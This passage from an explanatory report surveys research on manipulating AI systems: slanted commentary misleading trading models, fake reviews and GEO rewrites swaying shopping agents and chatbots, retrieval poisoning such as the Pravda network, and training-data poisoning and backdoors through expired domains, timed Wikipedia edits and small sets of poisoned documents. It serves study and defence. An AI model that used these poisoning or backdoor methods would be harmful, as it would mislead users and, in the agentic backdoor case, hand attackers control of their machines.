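With neutral commentary, the market price was closer to the true value when language models took part than when all the trading was random. Every trade the models made pushed the price in the right direction. With slanted commentary, only 68% of Gemini's trades, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so, and the pricing error grew as the models' share of the market rose. When they were the only traders, the error was five to seven times as large as with random trading alone.

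Suppose a stock is worth $120 and trades at $100. A model that uses an estimate of $120 buys, but one that treats that estimate as 25–30% too high values the stock at $92 to $96 and sells, which pushes the price further from $120.

Adding more traders doesn't help if they share the mistake. Suppose there are N traders, the variance of each one's error is σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is

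σ²(1 − ρ)/N + ρσ²

The first part shrinks as N grows, but the second part stays the same. Ross and colleagues estimated both parts in a separate test that used seven models and no slanted commentary. The variance was 0.021 for one model, and averaging more models could not bring it below 0.010, so even a very large group would remove only about half of it. They expect shared commentary to raise the correlation for models of every kind, so using models from several companies would offer little protection. The market simulation didn't test such a mixture.

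They also found that more capable models made more similar choices, whether or not the same company had built them. Their paper takes its title from this finding, but the evidence is weak. It comes from 21 pairs of models, and the pairs are not independent because each of the seven models appears in six of them.

The slanted commentary included instructions as well as a claim about the company, so a model might have sold because it was following the instructions, even if the claim did not change its assessment of the company. A test with commentary that only described the company would show whether the claim alone was enough to make models sell.

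### How closely simulated markets resemble real ones

Byrd admits it is hard to show that a simulated market is a good enough substitute for a real one. The biggest difference between the markets in these studies and real ones is that few of the simulated traders learn from being misled. In the spoofing experiment, most of the book readers lost over $750,000 a day on average and kept reading the book the same way. A real firm would soon stop reading it or start to ignore suspicious orders. Real spoofers seem to face more resistance, since fewer than 4% of the attempts in the Canadian data succeeded. The simulation is therefore better evidence that a program can discover spoofing than of how much money the program would make.

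The slanted commentary had a similar advantage. Apart from the language models, everyone in that market traded at random, so nobody set out to buy the $120 stock when it was selling for much less. Wang and Saxena included traders who buy underpriced stock, and prices in their market recovered within minutes. When those traders bought twice as much, the false report never caused a crash with 200 agents, though it still did with 400.

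Wang and Saxena tested several other assumptions. In their main simulation, every agent decides once every four minutes. When the interval varied between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, down from 100%, but 600 agents did so in 97%. Mixing the three models made almost no difference after the false report. The number of agents needed to cause a crash also rises with the depth of the market, to about 1,500 in a market five times as deep.

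That is about 1% of the AI agents' trading accounts that the US broker Robinhood had reported by September 2026. But those agents would all have to hold the same stock, read the same report and make similar decisions within a few minutes. Researchers could learn how often real agents do this from a broker's records, but not from a simulation.

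## Manipulated reviews and search results

A fake review misleads a shopping assistant much as a false order misleads a trading program, by misrepresenting what other people think something is worth. But the trader cancels a false order within seconds, while a fake review or a misleading web page can stay online for years. Far more people can also post fake reviews than place false orders, because a review takes only an account and a few sentences.

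### How many reviews are fake

Review sites publish figures on the fakes they catch. *Combat AI With AI* (2023), Hospitality Today's *Tripadvisor blocks 2 million fake reviews in 2023* and PhocusWire give Tripadvisor's figures for different years. Tripadvisor (2025) also gives a count of AI-generated reviews. BOL News' *Trustpilot's global review, 2.7 million fake reviews removed last year* (2022) gives Trustpilot's figure.

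Other estimates rely on software that classifies text as human-written or AI-generated. *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content* (Knight, Bart and Yang, 2025) applied one such detector to Yelp reviews of San Francisco restaurants and Amazon reviews of camera and video products. *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* (Spero, 2025) used a detector made by Pangram, which also published the study. *31.5% of Holiday Shopping Reviews Are Likely Fake, New Study Reveals* (2024) is a press release reposted by the Journal of Cyber Policy.

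| Reviews | Period | Share | What the share counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripadvisor | 2021 report | 3.6% | Judged fraudulent by the site | *Combat AI With AI* |
| Tripadvisor | 2023 | 6.3% | Blocked as fake | Hospitality Today |
| Tripadvisor | 2024 | 8.7% | Rejected or removed as fraudulent | PhocusWire |
| Tripadvisor | 2024 | 0.7% | Removed as AI-generated | Tripadvisor |
| Trustpilot | 2021 | 5.8% | Removed as fake | BOL News |
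| Yelp restaurants | 2022, then July 2023 | 1.5%, then 2.3% | Flagged by a detector | Knight and colleagues |
| Amazon camera and video products | 2022, then 2023 | 3%, then 6% | Flagged by a detector | Knight and colleagues |
| Amazon best-sellers, front page | 2025 | 3% | Flagged by a detector | Spero |
| Holiday shopping | 2024 | 31.5% | "Likely" AI-generated | Journal of Cyber Policy |

The sites' figures count reviews they have blocked or removed, so they are a poor measure of how many fakes remain. Tripadvisor's share more than doubled, which could be due to better detection as easily as more fraud. Some fakes do get through. Which?'s *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews* describes a business with 4.9 stars on Trustpilot from 974 reviews. 91% of its five-star ratings came from people who had reviewed no other business. Trustpilot had already posted an alert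 about the business's misleading behaviour.

The detector that Knight and colleagues used flagged 1.5% of Yelp reviews and 3% of Amazon reviews before ChatGPT's release, when few reviewers could have been using AI. Most of those flags were probably wrong, so the increase since then is a better estimate of AI writing than the total share flagged. The increase is less than one percentage point on Yelp and about three on Amazon.

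The figure for holiday shopping is about ten times Spero's. Different products may explain some of the gap, but at least one of the detectors is probably unreliable for reviews, given how large it is. Detectors can also miss AI writing. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that neither people nor machines could tell AI-written fake reviews from real ones.

An AI-written review may still be genuine. Of the AI-written reviews that Spero found on Amazon, 93% had a "Verified Purchase" badge. Sellers can arrange purchases to get the badge, but some of these reviewers were presumably real customers who wanted help with their writing. People also still write many fake reviews themselves. Even if Tripadvisor counted all 214,000 of its AI-generated reviews as fraud, they would make up only about 8% of the fraud it caught in 2024. More than half of that fraud was businesses and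 their associates praising themselves.

#### Reviews after a new model's release

*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) studies the use of AI to fake reviews without relying on detectors. Its premise is that if people use language models to fake reviews, a better or cheaper model should change the reviews that are easiest to fake. Trustpilot verifies some reviews by linking them to a confirmed transaction or experience. Lerman and colleagues compared verified and unverified reviews of the same companies in the week before and the week after ten dates in 2023 and 2024 when OpenAI released a new model or cut its prices.

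After those dates, the average rating in unverified reviews fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ones. The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. New models had a larger effect than price cuts. Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms were using AI mainly to attack their competitors.

The timing is good evidence that language models changed the reviews in some way, but weaker evidence about who wrote them, because a real customer with a grievance can also use a new model to write a complaint. The main tests showed no significant change in the number, length or similarity of reviews, though there were short bursts of reviews after new models came out. The effect is also small. If it applied evenly to every unverified review, it would add about 1,900 one-star reviews over the ten weeks.

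By contrast, most of the fake reviews Tripadvisor caught were favourable. Both results could be right because, as Lerman and colleagues acknowledge, Trustpilot's filters may be better at removing self-praise than attacks.

#### Honest reviews that readers distrust

AI writing can make a review site less useful even when the reviews are honest. In an experiment by Knight and colleagues, people rated reviews as less helpful and persuasive when told that ChatGPT had written them, whether or not it had. They rated AI-written reviews as highly as human ones when told that a person had written them. The penalty largely disappeared when the researchers said the review was based on a verified experience, so people seem to object more to the possibility that a review is fake than to AI writing itself.

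The same distrust may explain why reviews that the detector flagged after ChatGPT's release received fewer "useful" votes on Yelp and fewer "helpful" votes on Amazon, by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations. When readers ignore a true review because it sounds machine-written, they lose its information, so the dilution that fakers cause also harms honest reviewers.

### How ratings sway shopping agents

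In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had shopping agents choose between two products of the same type, with similar prices and ratings, on a mock shopping site. They varied the prices, ratings and labels such as "best seller". They tested 17 models in over 80,000 trials and had 30 people make the same choices. A higher rating made people 5 percentage points more likely to choose a product. Agents' responses to ratings, prices, labels and product order were often three to ten times as large as people's, and the largest exceeded 90 percentage points.

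The agents' strong response to ratings may have been reasonable, since they had no information about what the user wanted, and the higher-rated product is probably better if ratings are honest. But a strong response makes faking more profitable. Suppose 1,000 shoppers choose between two products, and a seller's fake reviews give one of them the higher rating. The seller gains 50 sales if the rating raises the chance of selection by 5 percentage points, and 500 if it raises it by 50.

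Agents don't always choose the better-rated product when the difference is very small. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents eight products in a two-row grid. When the products were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose that one 29% of the time.

Allouah and colleagues also randomly varied the products' positions on the page, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. All the models they tested favoured products with higher ratings and more reviews, as well as products in the top row. They estimate that moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied the odds of a model choosing it over a given rival by about 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If a site's ranking software also rewards good reviews, fake reviews could help a product both by improving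 its rating and by moving it up the page.

These preferences can change suddenly. An earlier version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, and an update reversed that preference. A seller who had adapted to the old version would have lost the advantage even if the products and reviews stayed the same.

#### Changing the product description

Sellers can also influence agents without manipulating reviews. Allouah and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite a product's description after studying competitors' sales. One rewrite significantly increased the product's market share in a quarter of their experiments, and the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model. These gains are large for a few edits, since an equal share among the eight products would be 12.5%.

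As with pages written to rank highly, such edits harm buyers only if they draw agents away from better products.

Altered photographs can also mislead agents. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), researchers subtly altered a picture of a cheap watch so that models would process it much like a picture of a Rolex. The models had preferred a more expensive Casio, but all recommended the cheap watch after the change. A person looking at the same page would have little reason to change their mind, so the false signal is aimed only at automated readers.

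### From a web page to an AI answer

A page has to get through several stages before it can influence an AI answer. Even if the page is in the search index, the system may answer without searching. If it does search, it retrieves some pages, ranks them and gives the top few to a language model, which selects which ones to cite.

Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, expresses the chance that an answer cites a page as a product:

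P(cited) = P(search) × P(retrieved | search) × P(cited | retrieved)

Suppose a chatbot runs a search for 42% of questions, retrieves a page in 10% of those searches, and cites the page 30% of the times it retrieves it. The page is then cited in 1.26% of answers. If the owner rewrites the page so that the chatbot cites it 42% of the times it retrieves it, but the new wording cuts retrieval to 7% of searches, the page is cited in 1.23% of answers, and the owner gains nothing.

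Publishers can try to influence every stage except the decision to search. They can put more pages in the index, match the wording of likely questions, imitate the signs of quality that ranking software uses, or write passages that are easy for a model to quote. Most experiments test only the last method, because the researchers give the pages directly to the model.

For an unknown company, retrieval may be the bigger obstacle. Martinez describes a study by Sharma of 112 startups, in which ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of their products by name but mentioned them in only 3.3% of answers to general questions about that type of product. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026), which covered 102 brands, found that a brand's existing stature was the main influence on its visibility in AI answers. Its data came from a company that sells advice on visibility and would have had more reason to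 report that rewriting works.

### Rewriting pages for AI readers

*Generative engine optimization*, or GEO, is the practice of trying to make pages more prominent in AI answers. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in 2023, and their paper is the source of the often-repeated claim that GEO can increase visibility by up to 40%. As Martinez explains, they gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each of 10,000 questions and rewrote one of the five pages in various ways. Adding quotations worked best, raising the page's share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2% on a measure that gave earlier passages more weight.

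That is a relative gain of 41%, but only for a page the model had already received. The five shares also had to add up to 100%, so one page could gain only if others lost. Adding references to the fifth-ranked page more than doubled its share, while adding them to the top page cut that page's share by 30%.

Later tests found less benefit from rewriting pages. C-SEO Bench tested rewriting methods on different tasks and subjects, and only three of the 54 combinations produced a significant improvement. Moving a page higher in the model's input list had more effect than most rewrites. Another benchmark, SAGEO Arena, included retrieval and ranking over 171,000 documents. Rewriting the main text of a page made it about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 search results and 6% less likely to appear among the final citations.

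#### A test on current chatbots

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, tested rewritten pages on GPT-6, Gemini 3.6 and Grok. They invented 80 brands and published six versions of each brand's product on a public website. The versions had the same specifications and almost the same prices, but five had descriptions and reviews rewritten by different GEO methods. The researchers gave each chatbot the six addresses and asked it to rank the products.

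Text produced by CORE, a method that repeatedly revises text according to how models rank it, came first in 76% of ChatGPT's rankings, 68% of Grok's and 66% of Gemini's. If the chatbots had chosen at random, each version would have come first about 17% of the time. CORE's final revisions used feedback from ChatGPT, which might explain its score there, but not why it did almost as well with Grok and Gemini.

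The result depended on the model and on how the researchers presented the pages. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly instead of visiting the site, usually ranked CORE's version last. ChatGPT ranked CORE's version first 74% of the time with the addresses in one order and 94% with the order reversed. Any two of the chatbots that visited the site agreed on the best version for only about half to two-thirds of the brands.

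Since the six products were identical, a shopper would have lost nothing by following the ranking. The same rewriting could raise a worse product above a better one, but this experiment didn't test that. Some of the rewriting was clearly misleading, though. An automated check flagged 86 of the 400 rewritten descriptions for numbers that the specifications contradicted or didn't support. The 86 included all 80 descriptions from a method designed to add statistics.

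The experiment shows that wording can sway current chatbots when they read real web pages, but it does not show that they would have found those pages unaided. Evidence on ordinary web traffic is scarcer. Martinez cites a study by Watanabe and Nakayashiki of a website whose owner changed some pages to suit AI readers. Total visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the unchanged pages also rose 3.5-fold as ChatGPT grew. After allowing for this growth, the researchers estimated that the changes multiplied visits by 1.8, but a stricter check could not rule out chance.

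### A few documents in a large collection

An attacker who wants a model to give one particular wrong answer needs much less influence than a seller who wants more visibility everywhere. PoisonedRAG, a 2024 experiment on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), showed that a few documents planted in a very large collection could control a model's answer to a chosen question. *AI Agent Traps*, by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, lists this among the threats to agents and describes the aim as getting agents to treat an attacker's statements as verified fact.

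The size of the collection offers little protection because the model receives only a few documents at a time. Many retrieval systems convert the question and every document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then return a fixed number of documents most similar to the question. Suppose a system returns five documents, and an attacker adds five to a collection of a million, or 0.0005% of the total. If all five are more similar to a certain question than any genuine document, the model receives only the attacker's documents when it answers that question. For almost every other question, the system retrieves none of them.

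The attack is harder if many genuine documents address the question, because the planted ones have to outrank them. If only two of five planted documents do, the model can detect that its sources conflict. An attacker also needs to be able to add documents, which may be difficult in a company's private collection but is easy on the open web.

*AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026) describes a harmless case. In February 2026, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, were describing an invented cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath, who wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese. Hardly anyone else would have written about the cat, so a search could find nothing to contradict the story. Researchers use the term *data void* for subjects like this, which reliable sources have barely covered.

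### The Pravda network

The best-known dispute about manipulated AI answers concerns Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Russian websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, argued that the network's likely audience was automated systems. Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* quotes the group's reasoning that the sites are hard for people to use but repeat the same stories in many places, which is likely to attract crawlers. The group called this "LLM grooming".

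The network publishes thousands of articles a day, although estimates vary. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* gives a total of 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. According to Pulse-Z, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue put the 2024 rate at about 6,000 a day and found that it reached as many as 23,000 a day by May 2025.

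In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false claims that the network had spread and reported that they repeated the claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), criticises NewsGuard's method. NewsGuard hadn't published all its prompts, some of the prompts were obscure and designed to get around safety filters, and it counted some answers as repeating a claim even though the chatbot had identified the claim as disinformation.

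In April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 questions four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, collecting 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. How often the chatbots cited these sites depended heavily on the type of question.

| Type of question | Answers | Answers that cited Pravda |
|---|---|---|
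| Three widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Five specific claims from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 |
| Five obscure claims found in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

Only four of the 34 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to disinformation, but about a third of them presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". A reader could easily take that to mean the claim was plausible.

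This is good evidence against NewsGuard's 33% as an estimate of what ordinary users see. UTS (2025) describes an informal retest that also found no links to Pravda. But the study by Alyukov and colleagues is too small to estimate the risk reliably. Its 416 answers cover only 13 questions, and repeating a question doesn't show how a chatbot would answer a different one. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, seven in each city. That is about as many as it would have given if it had always got two of the 13 questions wrong, so a slightly different list of questions could have changed the result considerably. Newer models have since replaced the 2025 versions of all four chatbots.

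#### Manipulation or missing information?

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the citations better than grooming does. If grooming had worked, they argue, Pravda would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. Instead, it appeared only when the chatbots had few other sources.

This argument counts against the idea that the network has changed models' answers in general, but it shows less convincingly that nobody manipulated the answers. An organisation that wanted chatbots to retrieve its pages would have the most success on subjects that nobody else covers, so deliberate manipulation would produce the same pattern. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that NewsGuard itself described the network's strategy as partly about retrieval, not only training data. Alyukov and colleagues accept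 that people can create data voids on purpose, for instance by inventing a story so specific that no reputable outlet has had reason to check it.

The citations don't show what happened in training either. At least 17 of the 21 false answers did not use a Pravda link as support. Their false claims could have come from other websites, the model's training data or a guess. Copilot gave nearly all the answers that cited Pravda, while Gemini gave most of the false ones, so citing the network and repeating false claims seem to be largely separate problems.

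The two explanations have similar practical implications. Whether or not anyone planned the gap, chatbots would have something better to retrieve if reputable sources published an accurate page about each obscure claim. But propagandists can invent claims much faster than journalists can check them. No newsroom could answer 6,000 articles a day, although most of them repeat existing stories and probably never appear in an AI answer.

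### Search quality for readers in general

A planted answer about an obscure subject harms only the people who ask about it, and fake reviews of one product harm only its potential buyers and the sellers of better products. But readers in general lose out when signs of quality become easy to fake. For instance, a shopping agent can learn nothing from the statistics in a product description once every seller can easily add plausible numbers.

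If many publishers use generative engine optimization (GEO), they may all spend money and still rank in much the same order. In C-SEO Bench, the gains shrank as more competitors used the same methods. Readers may be worse off than before, because the pages now contain more padding and more unchecked numbers.

AI-written pages are already common among the sources that chatbots cite. Martinez reports a study by Allaham and Diakopoulos in which a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 cited pages as AI-generated. The researchers couldn't analyse 27% of the addresses, because the pages had disappeared, blocked access or contained no text. The study relied on one detector, and detectors make mistakes, as the Yelp and Amazon figures suggest. AI-written pages can also be accurate, so the 16% figure doesn't measure how much worse chatbots' answers have become.

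An AI search service can give a wrong answer because its sources are wrong or because it misreports them, and studies of its answers have to separate the two. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that the cited sources fully supported only 51.5% of sentences from four AI search services. In 2026, Xu and colleagues judged that about 11% of 98,020 claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked enough support. The studies used different services and tests, so they don't establish a trend, but they give no sign that AI search has become less faithful to its sources. Neither study shows whether the sources were accurate.

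*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared ordinary Google results with AI Overviews and Gemini on 14,212 queries. The AI systems cited substantially different sources from ordinary search, and slightly rewording a question changed their sources more than it altered ordinary results. Martinez cites work by Kirsten and colleagues in which 53% of the domains cited by AI Overviews were missing from Google's ordinary top ten, and 27% from the top 100. A site kept out of the top search results can therefore still reach people through an AI answer.

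Kirsten and colleagues also repeated their searches after two months. The two sets of ordinary results shared 45% of their pages, while the two sets of AI Overviews shared only 18%. This turnover may limit how long a planted page remains useful to whoever planted it. It also makes it hard to measure whether search is getting worse, because a change in the pages an AI system cites might come from a new version of the system rather than a change in the web.

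## Deliberate poisoning of public datasets

A planted page can mislead AI search, and it can also end up in a training dataset. Data poisoning is slower than the other forms of damage because the poisoner has to wait for someone to train a model. It is much harder to undo, though, because the model keeps the error after the page is gone.

### From a public page to a training set

Developers usually start with existing collections of web text. Many use Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies a large part of the web. Software strips the menus and formatting from each page, and filters remove duplicates, pages in the wrong language and text that looks like junk. These filters mostly check how a page is written, so a well-written page with false information can pass.

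Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that one archive, Common Crawl, supplied 97% of the documents available for the Dolma 3 dataset and all of those in the DCLM and FineWeb datasets. One page can therefore enter several datasets, each of which may train many models.

The keeper of a large image dataset usually publishes a list of web addresses with captions instead of the pictures themselves, because storing the pictures would cost too much or raise copyright and privacy problems. Users have to download the pictures from the original sites. If the keeper saw a dog at some address in 2021, a developer who downloads from that address in 2023 may get a different picture, because the site's owner can replace it at any time.

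In both cases, whoever controls a page when a program copies it can influence every model that later learns from the copy, even if the page was accurate the day before and the day after.

Most of what people put on the web never ends up in training data. To estimate how likely a planted comment is to get in, Graf and colleagues searched about 182,000 Common Crawl pages for comment sections, replaced some comments with their own in stored copies of the pages, and ran the copies through the tools that produced Dolma 3.

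| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| It passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| It passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Multiplying these gives about 0.13%, or one page in 750. That fraction of the archive is still larger than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but they don't work for poisoning because their content doesn't appear in the plain text extracted from the crawler's copies.

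The estimate for comments may be too high. A real comment would have to get past the site's spam protection and stay up until the crawler arrived, and Graf and colleagues tested neither because they didn't want to post on live sites.

### Expired domains and timed edits

An attacker who controls a page already on a dataset's list is much more likely to succeed. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheaply an outsider could get that control. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and decide what appears at its addresses. Carlini and colleagues checked the addresses in ten image datasets and found expired domains for sale in all of them. For $60 a year, someone could have controlled at least 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

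To check whether people still downloaded the pictures, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests, without serving any pictures. Over six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misidentified the targeted image in 60% of attempts.

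Their other method exploited Wikipedia, whose editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes. Developers train on official snapshots, which Wikipedia takes twice a month, rather than on the live site. A false edit that is live when the snapshot program reaches the article stays in that snapshot permanently. The program went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a particular one.

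Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have got into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. The median for other languages was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and its bans on vandals would probably stop a real attacker from reaching these shares. The estimates were otherwise cautious, because they were based on only one attempt per article, and an attacker could try again. The team made no edits and based its estimates on records of past edits.

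#### What dataset keepers changed

A *cryptographic hash* is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. If a dataset's maintainer publishes a hash for each picture, downloaders can discard pictures that have changed. After hearing from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six datasets added hashes, and Carlini's team added an option to check them to the most popular download tool.

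Checking hashes gives complete protection against swapped images, but it also rejects images that have been changed harmlessly. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the others. This gives dataset maintainers a reason to leave hashes out, and three large datasets released after the first version of the paper also had none.

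For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested visiting articles in random order, or waiting a day before releasing a snapshot so that it could include editors' corrections. They estimated that editors reverse half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the wait would leave a fifth as many bad edits in the snapshot. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness.

The team also looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains in this way. They searched two datasets for sites that had changed both owner and pictures, and found only a speculator who had bought a domain and was showing advertisements on it. The search was reasonable, but it was done several years ago and covered only those two datasets and one method.

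### How much poison is enough?

Much of the research on dataset poisoning concerns *backdoors*. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

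The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, even though the 13-billion-parameter models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones.

#### Counts and percentages

Earlier work had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, used 0.1%. To see why this matters, suppose an attacker needs either 250 documents, regardless of the dataset's size, or 0.1% of the dataset. Developers measure datasets in *tokens*, the pieces of words that models read. The poisoned documents in the experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens.

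| Size of dataset | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (the 600-million-parameter model) | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens (the 13-billion-parameter model) | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| 15 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | 0.000003% | 8.9 million |

If an attacker has to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, poisoning becomes infeasible for most attackers as datasets grow, and the largest models are the safest. If a fixed number of documents is enough, growth helps the attacker, because a larger dataset takes in more pages and so offers more places to put the 250 documents. Nobody has tested the last row of the table, though, and the threshold could be different for much larger models.

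The extra clean text doesn't dilute the poison, likely because the trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so training on more of it gives the model no evidence against what it learned from the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example.

Some attacks need more than 250 poisoned documents. *SilentCall* (2026) tested backdoors that make an agent misuse its tools, using poisoned examples added to the data for *fine-tuning*, the further training on a smaller dataset that adapts a finished model to a task. In 161 runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but this attack needed several times as many as the gibberish one.

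Mixing in clean data can strengthen a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) tested poisoned data meant to make a fine-tuned model answer in German when the user was called Michael. With the total held at 30,000 examples, the model never answered in German when all of them were poisoned, but it did so 58.7% of the time when 30% were. A developer who tested a suspicious file by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

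#### What the gibberish experiment left open

Gibberish is simple to teach a model, and a user would notice it at once. Souly and colleagues didn't test more complex behaviour in models trained from scratch, or whether the backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. They also added the documents to the datasets on their own, so the experiment doesn't show that an outsider could get them in.

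At the odds that Graf and colleagues found, an outsider would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 comments into the dataset, but would post only about 6,300 comments because most pages have no comment section. Their comments averaged under 40 words, while the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may well have less effect than 250 documents. Gibberish could also easily be lost before training, because some developers first have a language model rewrite web pages. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

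#### False medical claims

False claims are a different kind of poison because they need no trigger and clean text often contradicts them. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in The Pile, a public dataset, with medical misinformation. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions rose by 4.8% when the researchers used prompts meant to elicit them. The model did as well as before on standard language benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those would have missed the change.

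In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, or about 600 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. The percentage looks tiny, but this is somewhat more poisoned text than it took to plant a backdoor, and the effect is much weaker. NYU Langone's summary for physicians refers to "a significantly greater risk of medical harm", which could suggest a larger change than 4.8%.

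Competition from accurate text may explain the weaker effect. According to Alber and colleagues, most mentions of medical concepts in The Pile are in research papers and abstracts from the PubMed archives, which an outsider can't easily rewrite. Depression, strokes and blood pressure come up often, while the names of particular drugs are among the rarest terms. A few hundred false documents about a rarely mentioned drug could outnumber the accurate ones, just as a planted page can dominate search results on a subject nobody else covers.

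### Does later training remove the poison?

After the main training on web text, developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, mostly using data they control. If this later training removed the effects of poisoned data, the poisoning of public datasets would matter much less.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* found that the gibberish backdoor survived later training when 0.1% of the pre-training data was poisoned. Souly and colleagues instead continued training on clean web text, which gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. Two studies from 2026 tracked poison through later training in models of several sizes and got opposite results.

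Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault, and measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to the favoured brand's version of a sentence. The table shows the increase over clean models, in percentage points, when 0.1% of the data was poisoned.

| Parameters | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
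|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The models absorbed about the same bias at every size, but the larger ones lost more of it.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous backdoor, designed to make an agent run a command that would give an attacker control of the user's machine when a trigger appeared. They also poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then put the models through three stages of clean training to turn them into agents that operate a computer. With the more effective of two triggers, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 93% of test prompts, compared with 52% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. The agents almost never ran the command without a trigger, and they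 did about as well as clean models on ordinary tasks.

The two results may be compatible. Instruction training changes how a model answers ordinary questions, which could erase a mild preference between brands. But the later training used by Hu and colleagues did not involve the trigger, so it did not contradict what the model had learned about it. If that is right, later training is a better defence against slanted opinions than against backdoors. The studies also measured very different things, so the difference in results could have some other cause.

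The 93% figure comes from a dataset poisoned at a rate of 0.1%, or about half a million documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. Hu and colleagues also tried only 2,500 poisoned documents with the less effective trigger, and in a single training run, the agent ran the command for 1.4% of prompts. That is far from reliable control, though one success may be enough for an attacker who can reach many users.

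No model in either study had more than 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as severe in the largest commercial models. The trend in their data supports this, but the brand experiment, which used a different kind of poison, showed the opposite trend.

### Poisoning as protest

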